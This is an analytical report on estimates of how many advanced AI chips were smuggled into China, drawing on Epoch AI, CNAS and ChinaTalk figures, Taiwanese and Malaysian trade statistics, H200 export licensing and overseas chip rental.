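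The combined median of 660,000 is higher than the average of the two medians, 615,000, because both distributions have long upper tails. Very high draws from either distribution raise many of the averages. For example, draws of 500,000 and 2 million average 1.25 million.

Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified only if the errors on the two sides are unrelated. They are at least partly related because both sides draw on some of the same press reports, so the true range is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch also calls it "almost certain" that the total exceeds 300,000, which is hard to reconcile with the 5% chance in its own diversion model that the total is below 180,000.

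### The earlier estimates

Epoch took much of its resale method from an estimate for 2024 alone. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled that year, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In 2023 Grunewald and Fist had given even odds that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024, so the press reports of 2024 changed their view a great deal.

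Grunewald and Fist considered two routes. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 distributors advertising restricted chips in mid-2024 and had been in direct contact with 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed that the true number could be half or double that, giving a range of 38 to 150, and that each distributor sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month.

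The lower end, 17 chips a month, is about 200 a year, roughly the average per dealer in the press reports that Grunewald and Fist collected. If all 75 dealers had sold only that many, the total would have been about 15,000 chips, so most of the estimate depends on much larger dealers. Grunewald and Fist justify this by pointing to single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. They admit that journalists are more likely to hear about large orders, but also think that professional smugglers may have escaped notice.

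The other route is through a cloud company in South or Southeast Asia that buys chips in bulk and sends some of them on to China. Grunewald and Fist assumed one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. They gave a 75% chance that smugglers used only shell companies in 2024, a 20% chance that they used both routes, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong. If prosecutors are right that Company-1 was already diverting servers in 2024, the 20% estimate was too low.

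The researchers also searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for restricted hardware, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for a server listing and 400 for a card listing. Applying those averages to every listing gives about 100,000 chips. This is weak support, as the researchers acknowledge. Only some sellers gave numbers, some of the listings were probably fake, and two dealers could have been advertising the same machines.

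Grunewald and Fist also caution that they concentrated on the ways smuggling could succeed and probably underestimated the difficulties. They also wanted to persuade Congress to give BIS more money, though that does not make the estimate wrong. They present it as a guide for setting priorities and say that it extrapolates from known cases.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates a cumulative total of 452,000 H100e. ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria took 140,000 for 2024 from CNAS and added 312,000 for 2025 from his own simulation. His median for 2025 had been 240,000 until prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges, which led him to raise the lower limit on smuggling.

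The low end of his range, 193,500, is the sum of the low estimates for the two years, and the high end, 1,345,000, is the sum of the high estimates. That is right only if the estimates for both years are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range should be narrower.

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e, 2024 | H100e, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 | – | 103,000 | – |
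| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 | 140,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 159,000 | 480,000 |

The 2024 figures in H100e differ mainly because of different assumptions about the mix of chips. Grunewald and Fist assume that about a third of the smuggled chips were A100s, each worth about a third of an H100. Epoch puts the share of A100s at about 17%. Zakaria counted every chip as an H100, arguing that nobody would risk smuggling an older model. However, prosecutors allege that the Janford group smuggled 400 A100s in late 2024.

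A little over half of the gap between ChinaTalk's and Epoch's estimates for 2025 comes from the number of chips, and the rest from the mix of chip models. Epoch assumes that Blackwell chips made up about half of that year's smuggling, while ChinaTalk's figures imply about 30%. Epoch's mix is easier to defend, because the Financial Times found that the B200, a Blackwell chip, was the most widely available model during the H20 ban, and the missing Megaspeed chips also seem to be mostly Blackwells.

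The three estimates lie within each other's ranges, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, Epoch used CNAS's assumptions about dealers, and all three rely on the same few newspaper investigations.

### How much depends on Super Micro and Megaspeed?

The two largest cases account for nearly 90% of the computing power on Epoch's list. The simple calculation multiplies every alleged chip by 0.8 and divides by 0.25, so each H100e on the list adds 3.2 H100e to the result. Megaspeed's 111,000 H100e therefore adds about 355,000, more than three times the amount actually missing.

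The total is much lower on the sceptical assumptions that all of Megaspeed's chips are in lawful data centres and that Super Micro's diversion was limited to the $510 million prosecutors have quantified. The list then shrinks to roughly 59,000 H100e, and the formula gives about 190,000. This is close to the bottom of Epoch's range for diversion, so its model already includes the sceptical case but gives it a low probability.

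Megaspeed may also have bought more chips than Epoch assumed. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* from November 2026, the company has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, compared with the $4.6 billion behind Epoch's figure. Investigators would then have more chips to account for, but the higher total doesn't show that more are missing, because the extra chips could be in the data centres where Megaspeed said they would be.

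The discovery of a large smuggling scheme adds to the number of known smuggled chips, but it also means that investigators have found a larger share of the smuggling than before, so the estimated total should not always go up. If a model keeps the detection rate at 25% after every discovery, its estimate rises by more than three times the size of each new case. ChinaTalk's estimate rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Super Micro news, which shows how sensitive such models are to a single indictment.

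Double counting probably has little effect on Epoch's estimate. Epoch says the $1 billion of sales reported by the Financial Times may include servers from the Super Micro scheme, because Super Micro machines were popular with the dealers the newspaper described. This overlap does not inflate the total, because the sales are on the resale side, the indictment is on the diversion side, and Epoch averages the two sides instead of adding them. Counting the same chips twice on the diversion list would inflate the total, but Epoch thinks Megaspeed and Company-1 are different companies with different suppliers, and the press cases that might overlap with others make up only about 3% of the list.

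Nvidia has mostly disputed whether smuggling happens at all. Jensen Huang had said publicly that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Droulers, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). Senator Elizabeth Warren contrasted that claim with the criminal cases in a June 2026 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website. By December Huang had accepted that smuggling takes place.

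Nvidia also mocked the AI developer Anthropic for writing that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. A spokesperson told Fortune that American firms should not "tell tall tales". The numbers do not depend on such stories, because nearly all the chips on Epoch's list allegedly travelled as ordinary freight, bought by companies with plausible reasons to order them.

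Nvidia claims that smuggled chips make poor data centres. This concerns the chips' usefulness more than their number, but it is relevant because all three estimates count the chips that reached China. ChinaTalk notes that its tally does not subtract chips that have since burned out, and none of the models can show how many of the 660,000 H100e were running at the end of 2025.

### Smuggled chips as a share of China's computing power

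Epoch's estimate of a third depends on how much other computing power China has. Epoch says the 282,000 H100e in alleged cases equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies that legal purchases and domestic production total around 1.2 million H100e. Smuggled chips would then make up about 20% of the hardware in China at the low end of Epoch's range, 35% at the median and 57% at the high end.

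ChinaTalk estimates that China has 460,000 H100e of legal foreign chips, 904,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips and 452,000 H100e of smuggled chips. Smuggled chips are therefore about a quarter of the hardware in China, or again about a third using Epoch's smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100e. ChinaTalk also counts roughly a million H100e that Chinese firms rent abroad, which brings its total to 2.8 million and lowers the smuggled share to about 16%.

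A companion article in ChinaTalk by Nick Corvino, also called *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimated how much computing power China's AI companies would need for their work and arrived at nearly the same 2.8 million. The match gives some support to the total but provides little evidence about smuggling, because a slightly larger figure for rented computing power would offset 300,000 fewer smuggled chips.

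An official Chinese figure doesn't settle the question either. A reader comment on the first ChinaTalk article cited a government speech that put China's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. Chinese statistics usually give such figures for 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 does about one petaFLOPS (1,000 trillion operations a second). On that basis, the capacity equals about 1.6 million H100e, between ChinaTalk's totals of 1.36 million without smuggled chips and 1.8 million with them.

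The share also depends on what the chips are used for. Peak arithmetic speed, the basis of H100-equivalents, is a fair guide to a chip's performance in training a model but a poor one for inference, the work of answering users' requests. Memory speed often limits inference, so the H20, with slow arithmetic and fast memory, performs much better than its H100-equivalent rating suggests. Grunewald and Fist assume that an H20 reaches 80% of its peak speed on inference and an H100 only 12%. For training, they assume 60% for the H20 and 40% for the H100.

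If those percentages are applied to Epoch's figure of 660,000 and ChinaTalk's other figures, and Chinese-made chips are treated like H100s, smuggled hardware makes up about 31% of China's training capacity and about 20% of its inference capacity. Grunewald and Fist found a similar pattern for the chips China acquired in 2024, estimating that smuggled chips made up 10% of the new training capacity (range up to 40%) and 6% of the new inference capacity (range up to 30%).

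On 30 April 2026, Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its data on who owns the world's AI chips, according to its changelog. Its earlier figures for China leave them out. When Epoch first released the data, in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, it thought smuggling was unlikely to reach the millions of chips that Chinese companies would need to close most of the gap with the largest American companies. The April estimate is consistent with that, since even the top of its range is about 1.1 million chips.

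### Estimates for 2026

The highest recent estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the production and destination of AI chips. In November 2026 it estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, excluding the H20, the H800 and other models made for the Chinese market. The firm says the Commerce Department reached a similar conclusion. SemiAnalysis did not give a number of chips, so Tom's Hardware, in *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*, divided the power by each chip's rated consumption. That gives 1.5 million chips if all of them were B200s, at 1,000 watts each, or about 2.1 million if they were H200s, at 700 watts.

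This conversion is probably too high if SemiAnalysis counted the power of complete servers, which also have processors, memory and fans. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts and a B200 server about 14. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts would run between 840,000 and 1.2 million chips, or roughly 1.2 million to 2.1 million H100e depending on the mix. The lower part of that range overlaps with Epoch's, and the SemiAnalysis estimate covers most of another year's shipments. It still implies a total well above Epoch's median. It is hard to say which estimate is closer without knowing how SemiAnalysis traced the hardware.

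Fernholz's article *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* attributes an even larger estimate to Epoch, that about two million advanced chips entered China covertly in 2024 and 2025. Epoch's April report gives 466,000 for those two years. The two million figure may be a mistake or may refer to a different quantity, and it should not be read as an update of the April estimate.

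Epoch AI has since published an analysis of trade data, listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*, that is consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips reaching China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. At about $31,000 per chip, the price implied by Epoch's figures for Super Micro, that would be close to 100,000 chips. This total may include some servers that Epoch had already counted.

For 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, assumes that smugglers will move 4% of the chips that American companies planned to produce, or about 276,000, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). That is almost the same as Epoch's 280,000 for 2025, so the think tank is in effect assuming that smuggling stays about the same while production grows.

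It is unclear whether the flow has stayed the same. Epoch thought it might fall, because investigators had disrupted several large smuggling operations and the United States had loosened some of its controls on paper. Chinese server prices had jumped by April 2026, but this does not show that the flow fell, because growing demand would have raised prices even if smugglers were delivering as many chips as before.

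## What do trade records show about Taiwan's part?

Unlike indictments and press reports, customs statistics cover every declared shipment, whether or not anyone suspected the buyer. A server made in Taiwan that reaches China through Malaysia should appear twice, first as a Taiwanese export to Malaysia and then as a Chinese import.

Taiwan's lawful trade in computers is so large that trade totals can reveal diversion only if it runs to hundreds of millions of dollars. Taiwan exported $212.5 billion worth of computers and peripherals in 2025, a fifth of the world total, according to economics ministry figures in UDN. In the first eight months of 2026 it exported $574.3 billion worth of goods, 33.5% of which were data-processing machines, according to Chatterjee's *Is Taiwan’s AI engine on fire?* (2026). That is about $24 billion worth of machines a month. The 74 servers in the Keelung case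 would have cost about $41 million at American prices, or 0.04% of four months' exports of these machines.

### From Taiwan to Malaysia

Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from about $0.40 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware reported that Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, noticed the jump in data from Taiwan's International Trade Administration. *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) gives monthly figures of $1.12 billion for January, $627 million for February, $1.96 billion for March and $2.74 billion for April. Malaysia imported more in those four months, about $6.45 billion, than in all of 2024.

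This surge and the one in Company-1's orders both came just before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, and each could reflect either diversion or lawful stockpiling. So could an earlier jump in December 2023, which came just after the US tightened its chip controls.

A more basic problem with the series is that customs codes do not separate AI hardware from other computers, although Tom's Hardware calls the goods GPUs. Heading 8471 of the international tariff schedule covers data-processing machines, from laptops to AI servers, and 8473 covers their parts. The choice of codes can change the growth rate considerably. Tom's Hardware puts the increase between March 2023 and March 2025 at 55,117% in one article and 3,400% in another. These rates imply starting values of about $3 million and $56 million, so the two articles probably counted different goods.

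The surge did not continue at that pace. Taiwan's exports of all goods to Malaysia came to $3.46 billion in May 2026, according to the Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center's *Taiwan-ASEAN Trade Statistics May 2026* (2026). That is only about a quarter more than the April 2025 peak for computers alone, and it includes many other goods, so computer exports were probably below the peak.

### Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Japan

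The growth has moved to other destinations. The figures below cover all goods, because Taiwan's monthly releases do not break down server exports by country. Most come from Taiwan's finance ministry, as reported in 何 (2026), *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高*, and 聯合新聞網's *財部：前10月對美出口占比31.7% 寫近36年同期新高*. The rows for Singapore and Malaysia combine the May 2026 statistics with the Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center's *Taiwan-ASEAN Trade Statistics October 2025* (2025). ASEAN is the eleven-member Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

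| Destination | Month | Taiwan's exports, all goods | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 2026 | $32.9 billion | Up 55.9% in a year |
| China and Hong Kong | October 2026 | $20.4 billion | Up 42.9% in a year |
| ASEAN | October 2026 | $18.5 billion | Up 83.8% in a year |
| Japan | October 2026 | $3.7 billion | Up 49.6% in a year |
| Singapore | May 2026 | $7.9 to $9.5 billion | At least double October 2025 |
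| Malaysia | May 2026 | $3.5 billion | Down 1% from October 2025 |

Singapore's figure is a range because the published total for its trade with Taiwan does not equal the sum of the published imports and exports. At either end of the range, Singapore accounts for at least half of the growth in Taiwan's exports to ASEAN between those two months. Taiwan's exports to Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam and six smaller markets together were between $5.8 billion and $7.5 billion in May.

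AI hardware is clearly behind much of this. Taiwan's exports of servers and of graphics cards both reached records in October 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *10月出口創紀錄寫5大亮點 連36紅為史上最長成長週期*. The finance ministry has a lawful explanation for the shift towards Southeast Asia. It says companies are moving production out of China and the region has become a manufacturing centre for them, according to 聯合新聞網's *「非紅供應鏈」發酵 我出口東協年增93%*. This would explain exports of chips and components more easily than exports of finished servers.

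The Swiss bank UBS compared imports with construction and found that the servers Indonesia, Australia and India bought from Taiwan roughly match the progress of data centres there, UDN reports. On the Indonesian island of Batam, for example, developers plan a campus of about 0.4 gigawatts with room for up to 170,000 AI chips. The rough match makes diversion on the scale of a whole national market unlikely. It can't rule out the Keelung route, because the 50 servers that allegedly went through Indonesia held 400 chips, too few to show up in such a comparison.

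UBS also lists ten markets that together contributed slightly more than the United States to Taiwan's export growth from January to July 2026. The list includes Singapore, Thailand, Japan and Indonesia, but not Malaysia.

In late November 2026 Jason Chen, the chairman of the computer maker Acer, cited an article in The Economist on Taiwan's AI server exports to Singapore, Thailand and Australia. Chen questioned whether Southeast Asia needs so many servers or is passing some of them on, and urged companies to check their customers, according to UDN. He offered no evidence of diversion.

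Japan was the declared destination of the 56 servers that Taiwanese officers seized, and the American licence rules of November 2026 do not cover it. Taiwan's exports to Japan grew faster in October than in any month for 26 years, but the seized servers would have made up less than 1% of that month's total. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Rakyat Post. If shipments to Japan then rise steeply without new data centres to match, the trade statistics would give investigators a reason to examine those shipments.

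### Two records of the same trade

Taiwan's records of exports to Malaysia don't show what happened to the goods afterwards. To look for onward shipments, analysts compare one country's recorded exports with the other's recorded imports, a method called mirror statistics. Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI applied it to Malaysia and China in September 2026. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch finds the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling.

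Two such records never match exactly, partly because importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods and exporting countries usually leave them out. But adding 10% for freight, which is generous for goods as expensive as servers, raises Malaysia's figure only to $0.66 billion. Goods that leave in December and arrive in January also cause mismatches, but over two years these mostly cancel out.

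Smuggled servers can appear in Chinese customs records because Chinese law does not forbid the trade. An importer can declare a server truthfully, and proper papers make it easier to resell the machine or borrow against it. The exporter in Malaysia has more reason to hide the shipment. If some Chinese importers also hide their purchases, because Beijing has at times discouraged firms from buying American chips, the true gap is larger.

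Two seizures at Kuala Lumpur's main airport show how Chinese and Malaysian trade records could differ. On 5 June 2026 customs officers found 72 servers with advanced AI chips in the airport's free trade zone. The papers described them as "computer components" and listed Malaysia only as a transit point, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. On 15 October officers found another 30, declared as electric components, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Customs believes one syndicate was behind both shipments. If the servers had reached a buyer in China who declared them properly, China would have recorded servers, while Malaysia would have recorded parts or nothing.

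Malaysia introduced permits in 2025 for the export, transit and transshipment of powerful American AI chips, and customs relied on that requirement in both cases. This is hard to reconcile with the government's statement in November 2026 that it had no specific law against physical re-exports. The permit requirement also leaves open why Epoch's gap includes 2024, when exporters did not yet need a permit. They may have wanted to hide their shipments from American investigators, or the goods may have passed through the free zone without entering Malaysia's statistics.

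### Lawful explanations for the gap

The most plausible innocent explanation is that China generally attributes imports to the country where the goods were made, while an exporting country records the destination it knows about. If a factory in Malaysia sells an ordinary server to a trader in Singapore, who sells it on to Shenzhen, China may record an import from Malaysia that Malaysia recorded as an export to Singapore. Provided the server contains no restricted chip, nobody has broken a rule.

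Malaysia makes servers in large numbers. TrendForce (2025) reports that Wiwynn, a Taiwanese manufacturer, began mass production of server racks in the southern state of Johor in 2023 and added motherboards in 2024. Super Micro's plant in the same state started shipping at the end of 2024 and can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. These factories also give Taiwan a lawful reason to export parts to Malaysia. But China has large server makers of its own, so it is not obvious why its companies would import billions of dollars' worth of ordinary servers from Johor. Smuggling is therefore the more likely explanation for much of the gap, though probably not all of it.

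Country of origin also limits how much of the $3 billion can be attributed to Taiwan. If smugglers move a Taiwanese-built server through Malaysia and the Chinese importer declares its origin correctly, China records it as coming from Taiwan, so it never enters the comparison with Malaysia. The gap could therefore include machines assembled in Malaysia and leave out Taiwanese machines that took the same route.

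The whole two-year gap is only about half of what Taiwan sent Malaysia in the first four months of 2025. Some of the rest may have gone to China through other countries or under other descriptions, but much of it must have stayed in Malaysia or gone into machines for other markets. *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom* (Chai, 2026) describes how American and Chinese companies both run data centres there, and warns that the facilities expose Malaysia to transshipment scandals and possible trade penalties.

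Nvidia's accounts do not help establish Taiwan's part, because they sort revenue by the customer's billing address. In early 2025 Singapore accounted for about 18% of the company's revenue but received only 1% to 2% of its shipments, according to Fortune (2025). A server billed to Singapore but delivered to Malaysia counts toward Singapore in Nvidia's accounts and toward Malaysia in customs data, so the difference between the two is not evidence of diversion.

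### Where the computing power ends up

Epoch AI extended this work to the whole world in October 2026 with its AI Chip Imports explorer, which combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. According to the explorer, about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Taiwan is mainly an exporter in these data. UBS says Taiwan has become the largest source of America's AI hardware imports since AI chatbots appeared.

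In April 2026 Epoch estimated that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's computing power, and its figures imply that China's lawful purchases and domestic chips made up another 5% or 6%. The total of 8% or 9% is closer to the explorer's 10% than the lawful share alone. This only weakly supports the smuggling estimate, because the explorer's data extend later and China has been making more chips in the meantime.

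The explorer counts hardware by location, so a server in Johor that a Chinese company rents counts as Malaysian. If diverted servers appear in Malaysia's import records but in no country's export records, an analyst could easily count them in the wrong country or in two countries.

### False papers in Taiwan, or diversion afterwards?

The Keelung case is the only public one in which exporters allegedly lied to Taiwanese customs about where AI servers were going. It involved 74 servers containing 592 B300 chips. If a B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, the figure Epoch uses for the B200, the servers are the equivalent of about 1,500 H100s. By the US regulators' measure, the total is roughly 2,100.

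The Keelung servers, which total 1,500 H100e, left between January and April 2026. Epoch estimates that 480,000 H100e were smuggled in 2025, or about 110,000 in twelve weeks, the time between the first and last Keelung shipments. If smuggling continued at that rate, the Flying Tiger group supplied a little over 1% of it. The 1,500 H100e equal about 0.2% of Epoch's estimate of 660,000 for all smuggling through the end of 2025 (0.1% to 0.5% across Epoch's range), though they left too late to be part of that total.

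Far more hardware in the known cases allegedly left Taiwan with truthful customs papers and was diverted later, as Company-1's servers and the Gigabyte rack were.

| Case | Declared buyer and destination on leaving Taiwan | Chips that allegedly reached China |
|---|---|---|
| Keelung | Allegedly false | 592 |
| Super Micro and Company-1 | Genuine, with a false end use | About 16,000 to 80,000 |
| Gigabyte rack | Genuine, according to Gigabyte | 72 |

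The lower figure for Company-1 is the $510 million that prosecutors quantify, divided by the average price per chip in Epoch AI's list. The higher figure is the total if everything Company-1 bought went to China. Some of those servers may not have passed through Taiwan, but if they all did, false declarations there account for at most 4% of the chips in the table.

Some loose chips may also have left Taiwan lawfully. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that some of the shipments C4ADS traced to Hong Kong started in Taiwan and went first to Vietnam, which has chip-testing plants and so is an ordinary place for exporters to send chips. The shipments' recorded values are doubtful, because some entries gave no figure for freight, insurance or weight and others had suspiciously round totals.

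The known cases are a biased sample, and the accidental discovery of the Keelung scheme suggests that false declarations may be harder to discover than large frauds by an established customer. But this bias is unlikely to explain the difference in size between the two routes. If investigators find a quarter of the diversion that happens after a lawful sale, as Epoch assumes for smuggling in general, then even on the lower Company-1 figure, diversion through false papers in Taiwan would be as large only if the authorities had discovered less than 1% of it.

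The airport seizures in Malaysia are a reason not to dismiss that possibility. The 102 servers were more than the Keelung group allegedly got into China, and they already had false descriptions when officers opened the crates. Malaysian officials say only that the October shipment came from an Asian country. If that country was Taiwan, false papers are a larger part of Taiwan's trade than the court cases suggest.

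## How else do Chinese firms obtain advanced computing power?

Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100e, about a third of the computing power inside China. Most of the rest comes from chips that Nvidia sold lawfully and from Chinese processors, many of which contain silicon made in Taiwan. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. A company that can buy or rent enough hardware lawfully has little reason to pay a smuggler's price.

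### Weaker chips that need no H200 licence

Until 2025 Nvidia's lawful sales to China consisted largely of chips it had slowed down to fit the US limits. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that about one million Nvidia GPUs legally reached China in 2024, mostly models of this kind. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, about 15% of an H100's. If all million had been H20s, they would have added about 150,000 H100e, close to the 159,000 that Epoch thinks smugglers brought in that year. (The H20's fast memory makes it worth more than that for inference.)

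H20 sales then collapsed. About three weeks after the August 2025 deal that was to give the US government 15% of the proceeds, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had not published a regulation implementing it, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s that quarter if the political obstacles went away. It sold about $50 million worth, according to VectorShift's summary of its next earnings call.

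The Chinese government was one of the obstacles to buying Nvidia chips. In September 2025 China's internet regulator ordered companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia designed for China, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*. A year later the same two companies and Tencent ordered more than three million of a similar card, the RTX PRO 5500, at about $11,400 each. Either the government has relaxed its position or the companies expect it to.

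Buyers might receive only 5% to 10% of the cards they ordered, according to one source in *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Commercial deliveries start in the first quarter of 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent Order Over $35 Bln Of Nvidia Chips* (2026). The US exemption for chips not meant for data centres is capped at a TPP of 4,800, so if the card qualifies, 300,000 of them would add at most about 90,000 H100e.

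### The conditions for an H200 licence

The H200 has about six times the H20's rated speed. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both limits, with a TPP of roughly 16,000 and a bandwidth of roughly 4,800 gigabytes a second, while the B300 exceeds both.

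BIS will consider applications to export these chips case by case if the seller certifies that it meets a long list of conditions. The law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) lists them. Several protect American buyers: the chip must already be on sale in the United States, exports must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them, and the total sent to China may not exceed half the amount of the same chip that the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States.

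The seller must also affirm that no military, intelligence or weapons user is involved and that nobody on the Entity List will receive the chips or access them remotely. The seller must describe how the buyer screens its customers and secures the site, and name any customers in China, Russia and five other countries who will rent the computing power.

These are again written statements, the kind of check that allegedly failed in Keelung, though BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant parts. The risk is also different. Licensed chips are supposed to be in China, so the risk is that the wrong organisation there uses them. Finding that out would be harder for an American inspector than counting servers in Johor.

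The last condition is physical. An independent laboratory, headquartered and located in the United States, must test a sample of each shipment before export.

### From Taiwan to China by way of the United States

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The new policy applies only to exports from the United States, and BIS still applies a presumption of denial to direct shipments from Taiwan to Shenzhen. Nvidia therefore has to ship the chips to the United States first, where the importer pays a 25% tariff that Trump imposed by proclamation on 14 January.

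The detour lets the government collect its share. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows them on imports, and according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, the chips must pass through US territory for the 25% cut to be legal. The National Law Review reports that the importer gets no refund when the chips leave again. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) gives a reported price for Chinese buyers of about $27,000 a chip. If customs officers valued the chips at that price, the tariff would be $6,750 per chip.

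The same think tank estimates that the 50% cap would permit exports of between 787,000 and one million H200s. Nvidia could have supplied most of that from stock, since it had about 700,000 H200s in late 2025 and made some 250,000 more by early March. Whether it should be allowed to make more for China is disputed. The Institute for Progress argues that new H200s use high-bandwidth memory that would otherwise go into B200s, so every 100,000 of them would delay about 75,000 B200s, and the United States would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. If BIS agreed, the condition on factory capacity would rule out any further production for China. The calculation assumes that memory makers cannot expand supply at all, which is nearly true for 2026 but may not be later.

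### Beijing's own limits

By May 2026 the US had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 chips each, but none had received any. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies in January that they would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as university research. Engadget reports that Beijing also worried about hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through American territory, which they had to do for the sales to be legal under US rules.

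The first real deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. Together, these made up about 5% of the 400,000-plus chips that Beijing had cleared for three companies in January. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* gives the share as about 2.5%, which counts only one of the two deliveries. It also reports that China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, approves each purchase separately.

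Beijing wants the companies to keep most of their US-approved chips outside the mainland, chiefly in Hong Kong. Hong Kong has too little data-centre capacity for so many chips. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* calculates that 500,000 H200s would need about 625 megawatts of power, more than the 581-megawatt capacity of all the territory's data centres.

Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. An H200 counts as one H100 equivalent, so the stockpile is almost as large as Epoch's estimate of all the computing power smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

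The number of H200s that have entered the mainland is uncertain. Reuters' sources say that "several" large internet companies have about 10,000 each, which suggests a few tens of thousands. Nvidia's accounts give a rough ceiling. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October 2026. At $27,000 each that is about 89,000 chips, some of which may never have left Hong Kong. The stockpile of 600,000 would be worth about $16 billion at that price, so Nvidia probably still owned most of it.

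Kress, by then interim chief executive, said on 17 November that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" these chips to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). She gave no reason. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that Huang, whom the board reinstated six days later, has since told lawmakers that America is stronger when its companies compete in China within national-security limits.

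The unofficial price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China had risen above 6 million yuan (about $900,000) by the end of October, three times its level a year earlier. A licensed buyer would pay about $216,000 for the eight chips. Washington had already agreed to H200 sales, so much of the premium must come from Beijing's limits and from scarcity, but it still makes smuggling profitable. Three of Reuters' sources said small quantities of H200s were reaching the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes.

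### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can avoid both governments' import rules by renting chips that stay abroad. It signs a contract with a cloud company that owns servers in Malaysia, for example. Its engineers log in over the internet, upload their data and code, train a model and download its weights, which are a file of numbers. The company can then run the model on other chips at home.

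Renting chips in data centres abroad was generally lawful for Chinese firms until November 2026, when BIS began requiring licences for chips going to data centres that give Chinese-owned companies large amounts of computing power. The older rules controlled the movement of goods, and in a rental no goods moved. A Chinese firm's foreign subsidiary needed a licence to buy the chips, but a Malaysian or American company could buy them and rent them to the same firm. Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs* describes the condition as "a compliant third party" owning and managing the hardware.

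In the best-known case, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data in their luggage, used Nvidia chips in data centres there to build AI models, and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that AFP summarised in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025). Carrying a large dataset by hand can be faster and harder to notice than sending it over the internet. A petabyte, which a large collection of video can easily fill, takes about three months to send over a one-gigabit line.

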